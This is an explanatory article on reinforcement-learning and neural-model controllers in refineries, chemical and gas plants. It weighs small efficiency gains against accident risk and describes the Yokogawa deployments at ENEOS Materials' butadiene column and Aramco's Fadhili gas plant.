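# Learned controllers in hazardous industrial plants: small efficiency gains and the risk of large accidents

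## What does a learned controller do in a hazardous plant?

A learned controller makes decisions using a model or policy fitted to data or simulation, rather than rules written by an engineer. Owners of refineries, chemical works, gas plants, mines and power stations have begun to use them to choose temperatures, flows and valve openings, mostly to save a few per cent of energy or get slightly more product from the same equipment. Much of that equipment holds flammable or toxic material, often hot and under pressure, so one wrong decision can cost far more than years of savings. How bad an error gets depends on where the controller sits among the plant's other controls and how it was built.

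### A distillation column

A distillation column is a tall tower in which refineries and chemical works separate a liquid mixture by boiling point. A heater at the base, the reboiler, boils part of the liquid. The vapor rises through the tower, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Some of that liquid leaves as the light product, called distillate. The rest, called reflux, runs back down the tower and washes heavier molecules out of the rising vapor. The heavy product leaves at the bottom. O'Reilly's *M13.1. Description of Distillation Control* lists five measurements for a typical column: the pressure, the liquid levels at the top and base, and the composition of each product. There are also five things to adjust: the heat added at the reboiler, the heat removed at the condenser, and the flows of reflux, distillate and bottom product.

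These quantities drift without control. According to course notes from the University at Buffalo, vapor from the reboiler raises the pressure and cooling in the condenser lowers it, so the pressure climbs if a column loses its cooling while the heat stays on. A column fills if it takes in more liquid than it lets out. Skogestad (2006) writes in *The Dos and Don'ts of Distillation Column Control* that even with the pressure and both levels under control, a column is "practically unstable", because its composition profile drifts unless another, fairly fast loop holds a temperature inside the column steady.

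On March 23, 2005, during a startup at BP's Texas City refinery, operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot column for over three hours while none came out, because one of them had closed the valve that should have sent it to storage. The level indicator falsely showed the level falling. Liquid spilled over into the overhead pipe, the pressure at the bottom of the pipe rose from about 21 to about 64 pounds per square inch, and three relief valves opened for six minutes into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The resulting vapor cloud ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the backup high-level alarm did not sound and the column had no automatic safety device on its level. No learned controller was involved, but any controller connected to that indicator, learned or not, would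 have received the same false reading.

### The layers of control

Plants divide this work among several stacked controllers, each slower than the one below it. The field devices (sensors, transmitters and valves) are at the bottom.

The layer above them consists of PID controllers, each of which moves one valve or motor to hold one measurement at its target value, the setpoint. A PID controller takes the error (setpoint minus measurement) and computes a valve position from three terms: one proportional to the error, one to the error accumulated over time (which removes any lasting offset), and one to the error's rate of change. Most chemical processes do without the third term, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). This regulatory layer acts within seconds, and much of its appeal is that it needs no detailed model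 of the plant. But each loop handles only its own measurement, and on a distillation column the loops interfere. More reflux and more boiling have nearly opposite effects on composition, so two composition loops can work against each other.

Model predictive control (MPC) deals with that interference and typically runs once every few minutes. At each step it uses a model and the current measurements to predict how the plant would respond to a series of moves. An optimizer, meaning any algorithm that searches for the action with the best predicted result, then looks for the series that minimizes the sum of two penalties. One grows with the squared distance between predicted values and their setpoints, and the other with the squared size of the moves. Both the predicted values and the moves must stay within stated limits. The controller makes only the first move, then takes new measurements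 and plans again. Its moves are usually setpoints for the PID loops underneath.

A still higher layer may optimize the economics of the whole plant. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) places this optimization at intervals of hours to a few days. It uses a steady-state model to minimize feed and energy costs minus the value of the products. Industry usually has no such layer, as Skogestad (2023) points out in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, and people do the economic reasoning or engineers build it into the control layer. Operators also start and stop units, put loops into manual and handle whatever the automation cannot.

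Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each control layer should be 4 to 10 times slower than the one below. After four of its time constants, a simple loop has moved 98.2 per cent of the way to a new setpoint, so the layer above can treat the change as complete. At a ratio of about 3 or less, the layers start to interact and resonate. A learned controller that changes setpoints too often could therefore make sound PID loops oscillate, even if each setpoint were sensible on its own.

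### Protective equipment and the safety envelope

Everything described so far, apart from the people, belongs to the basic process control system, which runs the plant from minute to minute. Separate equipment handles situations that this system cannot. Alarms alert the operator. A safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, automatically shuts the unit down, or "trips" it, when a measurement crosses a limit. Safety standards grade how reliable this system has to be. Relief valves open when the pressure gets too high. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant on which researchers compare controllers, has trip limits of this kind. The version in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) halts when the reactor passes 3,000 kilopascals (gauge) or 175 °C, or when the liquid in any of three vessels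 goes outside its limits. Safety equipment does not always stop an accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that safety instrumented systems and relief valves did not prevent liquid from overflowing into the fuel gas system at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022, and a fatal fire followed.

The safety envelope is the set of operating conditions within which engineers have judged the plant safe to run. The plant can leave this envelope even when a controller keeps every setpoint within its permitted range. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a simulated chemical process, sets such ranges for its agents and notes that they do not guarantee that the process stays within safe limits. A setpoint is only a target, so a pressure can overshoot it, and two setpoints that are harmless separately can be unsafe in combination.

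An optimizer is likely to push a plant toward the edge of its operating envelope, since the cheapest operating point often lies on a limit. Skogestad gives the example of a column that separates methanol from water, where the methanol may contain at most 2 per cent water and the most profitable product contains exactly that much. If energy is cheap enough, the best policy is to raise the boiling rate until the column is about to flood. The purity limit is commercial, but the optimizer's calculation is the same for a safety limit, and any margin adds to the cost.

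### Three ways to build a learned controller

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error, or from logged data, to maximize a numerical reward. For a column, the reward might be the value of the products minus the energy bill, with a penalty for approaching a limit. The algorithm learns a policy, usually a neural network that takes in measurements and outputs an action. It often also learns a value function, which estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state.

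Most of this trial and error takes place on a simulator. Engineers choose the simulator's equations, the reward, the measurements the policy receives and the actions it can take. The policy learns from simulated runs, including runs that would wreck a real column, so it is fitted to the simulator, including the simulator's errors. Penalties also don't guarantee that the policy stays within its limits. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, explain that the standard mathematical framework for RL with limits keeps the *expected* amount of violation under a threshold. A policy can therefore comply on average over many runs and still exceed the limit in a single run, but a plant needs the limit to hold at every time step.

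Where no good simulator exists, engineers can train a controller on the plant's own records, which is called offline RL. Each record holds a state, the action that the operators or the old controller took, the resulting cost and the next state. The algorithm again learns a policy and usually a value function, but it cannot try out actions, and engineers fix the reward and choose the records. The value function's estimates for actions that nobody took are guesses. Some will be too favorable, and a search for the best action will tend to pick those actions. One remedy, conservative Q-learning, raises the estimated cost of actions that are missing from the records. Bloor and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues, who used a related method to train a temperature controller for an industrial dividing-wall column (a distillation column with an internal partition) on historical operating data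 and then fine-tuned it online.

Such a policy is hard to test before it is used in the plant. The usual statistical method reweights the logged results by how likely the new policy is to take the logged actions, relative to the old one. But most industrial controllers are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in a given state. Where the new policy would act differently, the logged result gets a weight of zero and the records contain no evidence about the new action, so the method cannot evaluate the changes the test is meant to assess.

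The remaining approach is to learn only a predictive model of the plant and leave the decision to an optimizer. The model is often a recurrent neural network that predicts the next measurements from recent ones and a proposed control action. Engineers set the objective, the limits and how far ahead to plan. The training data come from plant records, deliberate tests or a detailed simulation. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) reports that researchers have used such models in MPC for batch crystallization, reactors and steam methane reforming, and that data availability remains an obstacle in industry. Himmel and colleagues explain that a plant with years of records can still be short of data because equipment fouls and ages and designs change, so old records no longer describe the current plant. New experiments may mean stopping production. A common compromise is a hybrid model, which keeps the known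 physical equations and learns only what they leave out. It usually extrapolates better than a model built from data alone.

This last design has a safety advantage because the limits are explicit constraints in the search, and an engineer can tighten one without retraining anything. But a pressure limit applies only to the pressure the model predicts, so the real pressure can exceed it if the prediction is wrong.

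These approaches overlap. Some RL algorithms learn a model of the plant and then train the policy on it. *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies* (Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah, 2025) describes how RL can tune the model, costs or constraints inside an MPC.

### Advice, setpoints and valves

The same learned controller can be a minor nuisance or a serious hazard, depending on what it is allowed to control. Suppose it wrongly calculates that the column can take much more heat.

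In advisory operation, an operator reads the controller's recommendation and decides whether to enter it. A wrong recommendation does harm only if the operator accepts it. That may well happen after months of good advice, but the operator at least has a chance to object.

In closed-loop operation, the controller applies its decisions directly. If it has authority over setpoints, it can raise a temperature setpoint, for example, and the PID loop then opens the steam valve to reach it. Engineers can limit how far and how fast the setpoint moves, and the other loops keep controlling pressure and level as long as their valves can still open or close further. But the lower loops cannot detect that a setpoint is bad, so they will move the plant toward it anyway.

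Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested this arrangement in simulation. A large language model wrote new composition setpoints for a 40-stage column every five minutes, with a rate limiter and a conventional MPC between it and the valves. In its best cases, which involved moving the column to targets away from its normal operating point, the language model accumulated well under half the error of a linear MPC working alone. When holding the column steady against disturbances, it accumulated about ten times as much error as the linear MPC. In one test it abandoned the product specification in six of ten runs, which stopped happening after Rosenthal changed a line of the prompt.

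A learned controller that moves valves directly has no lower-level control loop to steady the plant. It has to do the second-by-second work itself, and its mistakes reach the equipment at the next time step. Bloor and colleagues think that RL belongs at the setpoint level in well-understood processes, with proven controllers left to keep the plant stable. They see a case for learning the control policy directly mainly where good physical models are lacking. A controller can also have much less authority than it would need to choose setpoints. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, the AI layer may switch on either of two ready-made parts of the control system, and any part it switches on stays on until the run ends.

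### Model-plant mismatch, and why MPC belongs in the story

All three kinds of learned controller depend on a simulator, a set of records or a fitted model to represent how the plant behaves. When the controller takes action u in state x, the model-plant mismatch is the difference between the next state the model predicts, f(x, u), and the plant's actual next state, g(x, u). This mismatch varies with the state and action. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) uses a bound on the mismatch that holds only within a particular region of states. For certain classes of plant, a fitted model can make the mismatch arbitrarily small in a region with enough data, but this result does not apply outside that region.

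Mismatch also grows over time. A model that was good at commissioning gets worse as the plant slowly changes, or when a disturbance arrives that it predicts badly. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) treats the point at which control becomes unacceptable as something to monitor continuously.

Conventional MPC, which predates neural-network controllers, is an optimizer acting on a fitted model, usually a linear one that engineers obtain by experiment on the plant. Industry has used it since the mid-1970s, and it became common in refining and petrochemicals at the end of the 1980s. One major vendor has reported more than 1,000 installations, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019). These decades of plant experience are the best available evidence of how such a controller behaves when its model is wrong.

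That experience applies only partly to learned controllers. An engineer can compare the gains and delays of a linear model with what the column actually does, but can't check the weights of a neural network this way. People also understand that a linear model is good near the conditions of the original tests and worse further away. When Rosenthal used linear MPC on the simulated column, for example, the tuning that worked best at the normal operating point failed badly away from it. Even this familiar technology has spread more slowly than its supporters expected in the 1990s. Skogestad writes from experience that, outside refining and petrochemicals, most process industries still rely mainly on combinations of PID loops and other simple elements, so they don't have to obtain a detailed model and keep it up to date.

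## Why are small efficiency gains worth so much to plant owners?

A large plant handles so much material that 1 per cent of it can be worth millions of dollars a year. For example, a refinery might process 200,000 barrels of crude oil a day, slightly below the average for the 15 refineries that the US company Valero was running in late 2025, based on the capacity given in BIC Magazine's *valero energy beats third quarter profit estimates*. The refining margin on each barrel is roughly the value of the products minus the cost of the crude. Valero's was $23.62 in the second quarter of 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. refiner Valero Energy posts record Q2 profit, shares jump 2%* (2026). If a better controller gets 1 per cent more crude through the same equipment, the refinery earns that margin on 2,000 extra barrels a day. That comes to about $47,000 a day, or $17 million a year, minus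 the cost of the energy needed to process the extra barrels.

The sum changes with the fuel market. Valero's margin was $9.09 a barrel in the third quarter of 2024 and $13.14 a year later, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Valero Q3 2026* (2026) gives $39.24 for the third quarter of 2026. At those margins, the same 2,000 barrels a day would bring in $6.6 million, $9.6 million and $28.6 million a year. The 2026 figure is unusually high. *Elevated crack spreads and crude oil prices contribute to higher prices* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration, attributes that year's high gasoline margins mainly to disrupted refining in Russia, China and the Middle East.

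Small gains still matter when margins are low. The IEEE Control Systems Society thinks advanced control has had its greatest impact in refining and petrochemicals because margins there can be low. Valero's accounts show why. In the third quarter of 2025 its refineries earned a total margin of about $3.7 billion, but only $1.6 billion of that was operating profit. Running costs made up most of the difference, and many of them hardly change when throughput rises by 1 per cent. If none of them changed, 1 per cent more throughput would have raised operating profit by about 2.3 per cent. In the second quarter of 2026, when margins were much higher, the same increase would have raised it by only about 1.5 per cent.

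### Coal and copper

In a power station the gain comes from burning less fuel. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which describes a learned controller for coal boilers, reports that improving combustion efficiency by 0.5 per cent in a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. The paper gives no calculation, but a rough estimate is similar. If the unit burns 300 grams of coal per kilowatt-hour and generates the equivalent of 5,000 hours at full power each year, it uses 900,000 tons a year, and half a per cent of that is 4,500 tons. At an assumed $100 a ton, the saving is $450,000 a year, far less than the refinery's. But most modern units already reach a combustion efficiency of 90 to 94 per cent, so half a point is a noticeable part of the 6 to 10 points that remain.

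A mine's concentrator, the plant that separates valuable mineral from waste rock, can earn more by recovering more of the metal in its ore. Suppose it treats 100,000 tonnes of ore a day containing 0.5 per cent copper. One more percentage point of recovery yields 5 extra tonnes of copper a day, worth about $18 million a year at an assumed price of $10,000 a tonne. Recovery depends partly on how finely the mill grinds the ore. In *Grinding Mill Circuits*, Wei and Craig report a 2007 survey that drew 68 responses from people who run or study such mills. The respondents explained that grinding finer than the target improves extraction downstream but reduces throughput. A mill therefore loses money when it grinds either too finely or too coarsely. Half the respondents named lower energy use among the three main benefits of a control system, 54 per cent named higher throughput and 71 per cent named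 a more stable process. According to Wei and Craig, an earlier survey by Bauer and Craig found much the same across the process industries.

### How solid are the percentages?

Many of the published percentages come from vendors, or from studies that companies do before deciding whether to invest. The IEEE Control Systems Society quotes one major vendor's results as 3 to 5 per cent more throughput and 3 to 5 per cent less fuel. It also mentions a copper concentrator where a scheduling system reportedly raised throughput by 1 to 2 per cent. *Benefits from process control* (Marlin, Perkins and colleagues, 1991) comes closer to an independent estimate. More than 40 people from Australian industry, government and universities worked for over a year on a common method for estimating benefits and applied it to seven industrial cases. They predicted that better control could bring benefits equal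 to 1.4 to 6 per cent of operating costs, but these figures don't show what the plants went on to earn.

Even gains at the low end of these ranges pay back the investment quickly. *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement* puts the usual payback time at two months to a year. However, Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* reports that MPC and plant-wide optimizers commonly deliver only half of their original value within three years, partly because operators switch them off. A Shell survey found that advanced controllers were running 86 per cent of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants found 77 per cent.

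Nearly all of this evidence concerns conventional advanced control. A plant that still relies on PID loops and manual adjustment could gain several per cent from a learned controller, but might gain as much from an ordinary MPC. Where a good MPC is already running, a learned controller can add only the gains that the MPC has not already achieved.

### Less variation, then closer to the limit

Much of the profit from a better controller comes from running the plant closer to a limit. A plant such as the methanol column described earlier would earn most at the limit, but variation in some measurement forces the owner to keep the setpoint further away. A better controller reduces that variation, which may earn little by itself but lets the owner move the setpoint closer.

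Muske and Finegan, in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, set out the formulas that engineers use to predict this gain. In the commonest version the new controller may cross the limit exactly as often as the old one did. If X is the limit, m the old average, and s and s′ the standard deviations before and after, the average can move by

(1 − s′/s)(X − m).

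If the standard deviation falls by half, the gap between the average and the limit can fall by half too. Engineers often assume a reduction of about that size when they justify a project.

Muske and Finegan tested the formulas on a real 20-tray column that concentrates ethanol. The product had to contain at least 74 per cent ethanol by weight, and the column recovered more ethanol the closer it ran to that minimum. When people adjusted the product flow by hand, the product averaged 79.82 per cent ethanol, with a standard deviation of 2.495. With automatic control of the composition, the standard deviation fell to 0.263 and the average to 74.54, close to the formula's prediction of 74.62. The product was below the minimum about 4 per cent of the time in both cases.

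Nobody gets hurt when this ethanol is slightly too weak, but engineers use the same formulas for limits that protect equipment. Muske and Finegan give the example of a fired heater whose tubes have a maximum temperature. A tube that gets too hot can weaken and burst, and in a refinery it may be full of hot oil.

### The same upset from a higher setpoint

In a made-up example of how a controller affects the safety margin, a plant earns more the hotter it runs. The temperature has an operating limit of 100, and the safety instrumented system trips the unit at 103. Engineers allow 1 per cent of readings above 100. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the setpoint has to be 2.33 standard deviations below the limit, which is 95.34 when the standard deviation is 2. A new controller halves the standard deviation to 1, so the setpoint can rise to 97.67. If production rises in proportion,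 the owner gains 2.4 per cent.

If a cooling pump fails or a valve sticks and the temperature rises 6 units above the new setpoint, it reaches 103.67 and the unit trips. The same rise from the old setpoint would have peaked at 101.34, above the operating limit but below the trip point.

| Situation | Standard deviation | Setpoint | Readings above 100 | Peak in a 6-unit upset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
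| Old controller | 2 | 95.34 | 1% | 101.34 |
| New controller, full gain | 1 | 97.67 | 1% | 103.67, past the trip |
| New controller, half the gain | 1 | 96.50 | 0.02% | 102.50 |
| New controller, setpoint unchanged | 1 | 95.34 | almost none | 101.34 |
| New controller switched off, setpoint still high | 2 | 97.67 | 12% | 103.67, past the trip |

Routine variation and rare upsets have different causes. Routine variation comes from things like small changes in feed and steam, which a controller can correct thousands of times a day. Correcting these changes better does not reduce the effect of a failed pump. The usual statistics are therefore misleading when they make the project look like a large improvement in safety as well as profit. The trip was 3.83 standard deviations above the old setpoint and is 5.33 above the new one, so on a normal distribution the share of readings past the trip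 falls from about 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 20 million.

A short trial can't settle this either. Muske and Finegan compared four hours of data under the old control with an hour and a half under the new, while feed rate and composition stayed constant. That was enough to measure the ordinary variation. Even with a constant feed, the data from the old control had two peaks instead of a normal distribution.

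The last row of the table shows what happens if operators switch the new controller off and leave the setpoint at 97.67. The old variation returns around the new setpoint, so about 12 per cent of readings exceed the limit and, even without an upset, roughly 1 in 260 exceeds the trip. A plant whose controller runs 77 or 86 per cent of the time would face this regularly, unless someone lowers the setpoint whenever the controller goes off.

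### What accident risk would cancel the saving?

A trip usually only costs money, because the unit loses production until it restarts. But it is also a demand, an event that requires a protection layer to act, and protection layers sometimes fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a learned controller saves $2 million a year and that the plant's worst possible accident would cost $1 billion in deaths, injuries, destroyed equipment and lost production. Raising the yearly chance of that accident by 1 in 500 would cancel the saving on average.

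A few extra demands on the safety system are enough to reach the break-even point. If the system fails once in 100 demands, and every failure leads to the full accident, that point is one extra demand every five years. Real plants usually have further safeguards, such as relief valves, so the added risk should be lower. If only one failure in ten led to the accident, the break-even point would be two extra demands a year.

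A problem with this calculation is that it justifies more risk when fuel is expensive. At 2026 margins, the refinery's $17 million a year would justify an added 1-in-59 chance per year of the same accident. I'd be surprised if any workforce agreed to that.

 The people who work there have reason to want a stricter test than break-even.

### Who collects the gain and who bears the loss?

The owner collects the saving, although competition may pass some of it on to customers. People nearby also benefit if the plant burns less fuel. Losses from an accident fall on a wider group. Workers are closest to the equipment, and neighbours may breathe whatever escapes. Insurers pay for part of the damage and try to recover the money later through premiums.

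When supplies are tight, a refinery that stops for any reason can raise fuel prices even for drivers who live far away. Much of the refining capacity lost in 2026 was lost to war rather than bad control, but the effect on drivers is similar. Just before Labor Day, EIA put the average US price of regular gasoline at $4.07 a gallon. Refiners that kept running, like Valero, made record profits.

This split raises the level of risk at which the controller is still profitable for the owner. If the owner would bear only $400 million of the $1 billion loss, it breaks even at an added risk of 1 in 200 a year. When the added risk is between 1 in 500 and 1 in 200, the owner can expect to profit from the controller even though it produces a net loss for everyone combined. A company with 15 such plants, each with an added risk of 1 in 500 a year, should expect one extra accident about every 33 years.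 It may well survive that accident because its risk is spread across many plants, but a worker at the plant can't spread the risk in this way.

The gain is also much easier to see than the added risk. Meters record fuel and throughput all day, and an engineer can switch between the old and new controllers and compare. Wei and Craig found that such experiments were used to check benefits at 89 per cent of the milling circuits in their survey. But no meter shows a change in the yearly chance of an explosion from, say, 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 400. A manager who stays for five years has a 99 per cent chance of seeing the savings and no extra accident, which is one reason a clean record is weak evidence of safety.

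Refiners made a similar trade in 2026 by postponing maintenance. According to 董's *高盛警告：炼油厂停产规模已超此前最坏预期，全球成品油紧张或持续至2027年*, Goldman Sachs estimated in October that planned refinery maintenance that autumn was down 27 per cent on the year before, mainly because US refiners had postponed it. Goldman also warned that postponement raises the risk of unplanned shutdowns. Industrial Info Resources' *Some U.S. Refiners Deferring Maintenance from 2026 to 2027* also reports postponements, but its figure for US crude units, a drop of 144,000 barrels a day in planned outages, is small beside Goldman's global drop of 1.7 million. A refinery that postpones maintenance earns the high margin immediately, while the added risk of a breakdown does not appear in that quarter's results.

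### Other reasons to buy a controller

Emissions targets, like fuel bills, give owners a reason to save fuel, because a plant that burns less fuel usually emits less carbon dioxide. Reducing other pollutants can require a compromise with efficiency. Zhan and colleagues gave combustion efficiency four times the weight of nitrogen oxide reductions in their controller's reward, reasoning that efficiency is the main concern of many power plants.

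Staffing is another motive. Zhan and colleagues write that most Chinese coal-fired plants still use semi-automatic control and depend heavily on their operators' experience. When those operators retire, a controller trained on their records may preserve some of what they did. But it can preserve only what the sensors and logs captured, which probably doesn't include an operator's response to a strange noise.

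Changing conditions also make a fixed setpoint costly. Coal and ore vary between deliveries, and the best temperature or grind varies with them. Prices change too. EIA reports that US refiners shifted production toward diesel and jet fuel in 2026 because those margins had risen even more than gasoline's. Similarly, a mill that pays hourly electricity prices has reason to grind harder when power is cheap. Operators can make such changes by hand, but a controller can recalculate the best settings every few minutes, so it also changes the plant's operating conditions more often.

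### When steadier control makes a plant safer

Many control engineers would object that advanced control makes plants safer. The IEEE Control Systems Society reports that typical studies of advanced control in refining and petrochemicals find larger safety margins along with lower costs. Control Engineering's *Profitable Process Control* lists benefits including less variation between shifts and fewer problem loops and alarms that need an operator's attention, but says that savings from safer operation are usually hard to quantify and prove. The safety benefit is therefore as hard to measure as the added risk.

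The objection is reasonable, because an operator with fewer nuisance alarms is more likely to notice the one that matters, and each manual move is a chance to make a mistake like the closed valve at Texas City. In Wei and Craig's survey, 53 per cent of respondents said people mainly corrected the mill load by hand, and 47 per cent said an overloaded mill could force a stoppage. A controller that prevents overloading would prevent both the stoppage and the restart.

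Whether the plant as a whole gets safer depends largely on what the owner does with the reduced variation. In the worked example, leaving the setpoint at 95.34 gives steadier operation and keeps the old margin against upsets, but gives up the extra production that would pay for the controller. A setpoint of 96.50 keeps half the gain and still avoids the trip. Profit and safety don't conflict when the limit that is profitable to approach is unrelated to safety, as with ethanol purity.

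An owner can also take the full gain safely if the controller handles the upset better, for instance by cutting the heat as soon as cooling starts to fail. With a setpoint of 97.67, the controller would have to reduce the upset from 6 units to 3.67, or by 39 per cent, to keep the peak no higher than before. A conventional controller with a good model of the cooling system might manage that. A learned controller's ability to do so depends on whether its training included such failures, and a well-run plant has few of them in its records.

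## Where do learned controllers run chemical, refining and gas plants?

Learned controllers now move valves in at least three Japanese refining and petrochemical units and control part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. A chemical company uses learned models in Germany and Belgium, but only to advise its operators. A petrochemical complex in the United Arab Emirates has finished a proof of concept. Most of what outsiders know about these projects comes from the companies that sell or run the controllers. The most detailed account is of one distillation column that purifies butadiene, a flammable and carcinogenic gas used to make synthetic rubber.

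### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The column belongs to ENEOS Materials and is in Yokkaichi, Japan. It separates butadiene from other hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature, which takes a lot of heat. Some of this is waste heat, and the rest comes from steam, which costs money. Operators tried to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the liquid level in the column steady, because swings in the level can spoil the product. Rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly cooling the air. According to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes.

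In 2020, Yokogawa was looking for a plant in which to test RL, with a subsidy from a Japanese government program for industrial safety. The chemical company JSR owned the plant at the time. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that they had already tried and failed to automate the two valves with the ordinary control system and with advanced process control (a family of methods that includes MPC). Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the company did not want to replace conventional controllers that already worked well.

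This choice probably made the project safer than "direct control of valves" suggests. If a person could do the job by acting every 15 minutes, the process must be fairly slow, so operators would usually have time to notice a bad move.

### How the algorithm learns

The controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an RL algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018 to make RL practical for a whole plant. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* that a typical chemical process has so many units that learning a good policy takes a vast number of samples and a prohibitive amount of computation.

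Dynamic policy programming improves the policy in small steps. The algorithm tries actions in a simulator, estimates the long-run value Q of each action in a given state, and makes the better actions more likely. It also penalizes the new policy for differing from the old one. In simplified form, the update for each state is

new probability of action a ∝ old probability of a × exp(η Q(a)),

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose the choice is between opening a valve slightly and closing it slightly, both start at 50 per cent, and opening has an estimated value that is higher by 1. If η is 0.1, the probability of opening rises to 52.5 per cent. If η is 2, it jumps to 88 per cent. Early value estimates are often wrong, so small steps prevent a few lucky simulated runs from taking over the policy.

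The kernel is a function that measures how similar two states are. The algorithm uses it to estimate the value of a state it has never visited, giving most weight to the most similar states from the simulated runs. This saves a lot of trial and error, but the estimate is unreliable if the simulated runs included no similar states.

"Factorial" means the algorithm learns about each valve, or group of valves, separately. If every valve has ten possible moves, two valves have 100 combinations and ten valves have 10 billion. Learning about them separately leaves only 20 moves to compare for two valves and 100 for ten. The likely drawback is that the algorithm can miss moves that work well only in combination.

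Before the Yokkaichi project, the developers tested FKDPP on a simulated vinyl acetate plant. Yokogawa (2022) also mentions a 2019 experiment on a training rig, where the task was to control the water level in the lowest of three connected tanks. The research group continued to develop the method in *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022), which describes an algorithm that keeps improving its policy on the simulated vinyl acetate plant even when engineers choose its settings badly.

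Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute who worked on the algorithm, says in Yokogawa (2023) that reward design is the key to RL and should closely reflect knowledge of process control. The release does not give the reward for the Yokkaichi column, so outsiders cannot check how it weighs steam use against a steady level.

### From advice to control

The companies started in August 2020. They built a simulator of the column, trained the controller on it, and compared its decisions with past operating data, including data from when something had gone wrong. They also ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions were acceptable. If the engineers found its behavior hard to explain or could not see a clear energy saving, they went back to training.

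For the next six months the controller only gave advice. Operators reviewed the valve settings it proposed and typed in the ones they accepted. This made the test incomplete, because the operators would have rejected the strangest settings, whose effects the engineers most needed to know.

Closed-loop operation began on January 17, 2022 and lasted 35 days. According to Sakura, nobody had to take over and the column made no off-specification product. But in Yokogawa's case study, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask if it was OK to stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff now say they learn from such moves.

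The plant kept several safeguards around the controller:

- Rule-based limits restricted what it could do.
- The existing alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold.
- Operators could switch it off and return to conventional control.
- The companies had planned what to do if the AI system malfunctioned.

Sakura said the model "was never the only safety barrier". Control Global does not report how often the limits held the controller back. That number would help, because a controller that constantly reaches its limits relies on them much more than one that rarely does.

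A revised version of the model started running in April 2022, after a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Over the following year the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C and the feed changed daily. ENEOS Materials, which had by then taken over the plant, formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Staff say it keeps the level within 5 per cent of the target, and they would like to get within about 2 per cent. By 2026 Sakura had reported more than four years of operation, through regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model.

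Yokogawa's accounts seem to conflict on whether the model was replaced after a shutdown. The 2023 release says the same model could stay in use after workers modified the plant during a shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. The case study describes a new version that went into service after the shutdown in early 2022. The accounts could both be true if they refer to different shutdowns, or if the old model would also have worked. Either way, the controller did not run unchanged for all four years.

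### What the 40 per cent measures

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials report that the controller uses about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. A footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 release gives the baseline as the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level", which may be only part of what the column consumes. If, for illustration, maintaining the level had taken a quarter of the column's steam, a 40 per cent cut would reduce the total by 10 per cent, which would still be a very good result for a change of software.

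The other difficulty is that the comparison is with people, not with an MPC. Staff had tried and failed to automate the job conventionally, which suggests that an MPC would not have been easy to build here. But Yokogawa's accounts contain no data from those attempts, so we can't tell from them how much of the saving came from RL and how much from automating a manual job.

Four years without a model-related problem is good evidence of everyday reliability, but not of safety from rare accidents. With no serious events in four years, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is still about 0.75 a year, or one event every 16 months, far above the break-even rates worked out earlier.

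### Less amine and steam at Fadhili

Yokogawa's next large installation is in a more dangerous process, the removal of acid gases from natural gas. These gases, hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide, often come out of the ground with the natural gas. A plant sends the mixture up through a tall column, the absorber, while a solution of amine, which binds the acid gases, runs down. The clean gas leaves at the top. The used amine goes to a second column, where heat from steam drives off the acid gases, and pumps then return the amine to the absorber. Circulating more amine and heating it harder removes more acid gas but uses more power and steam. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes acid gas removal as one of the most dynamic and energy-intensive parts of a gas plant.

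Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that several FKDPP agents, each a learned controller, were jointly controlling this process at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant. Engineers had trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. They introduced the agents in three phases, optimizing one section at a time, until the agents controlled the core of the unit. Yokogawa reported that, in initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent and power use by about 5 per cent, while the process became more stable and needed far less manual intervention. It said a detailed evaluation was still under way.

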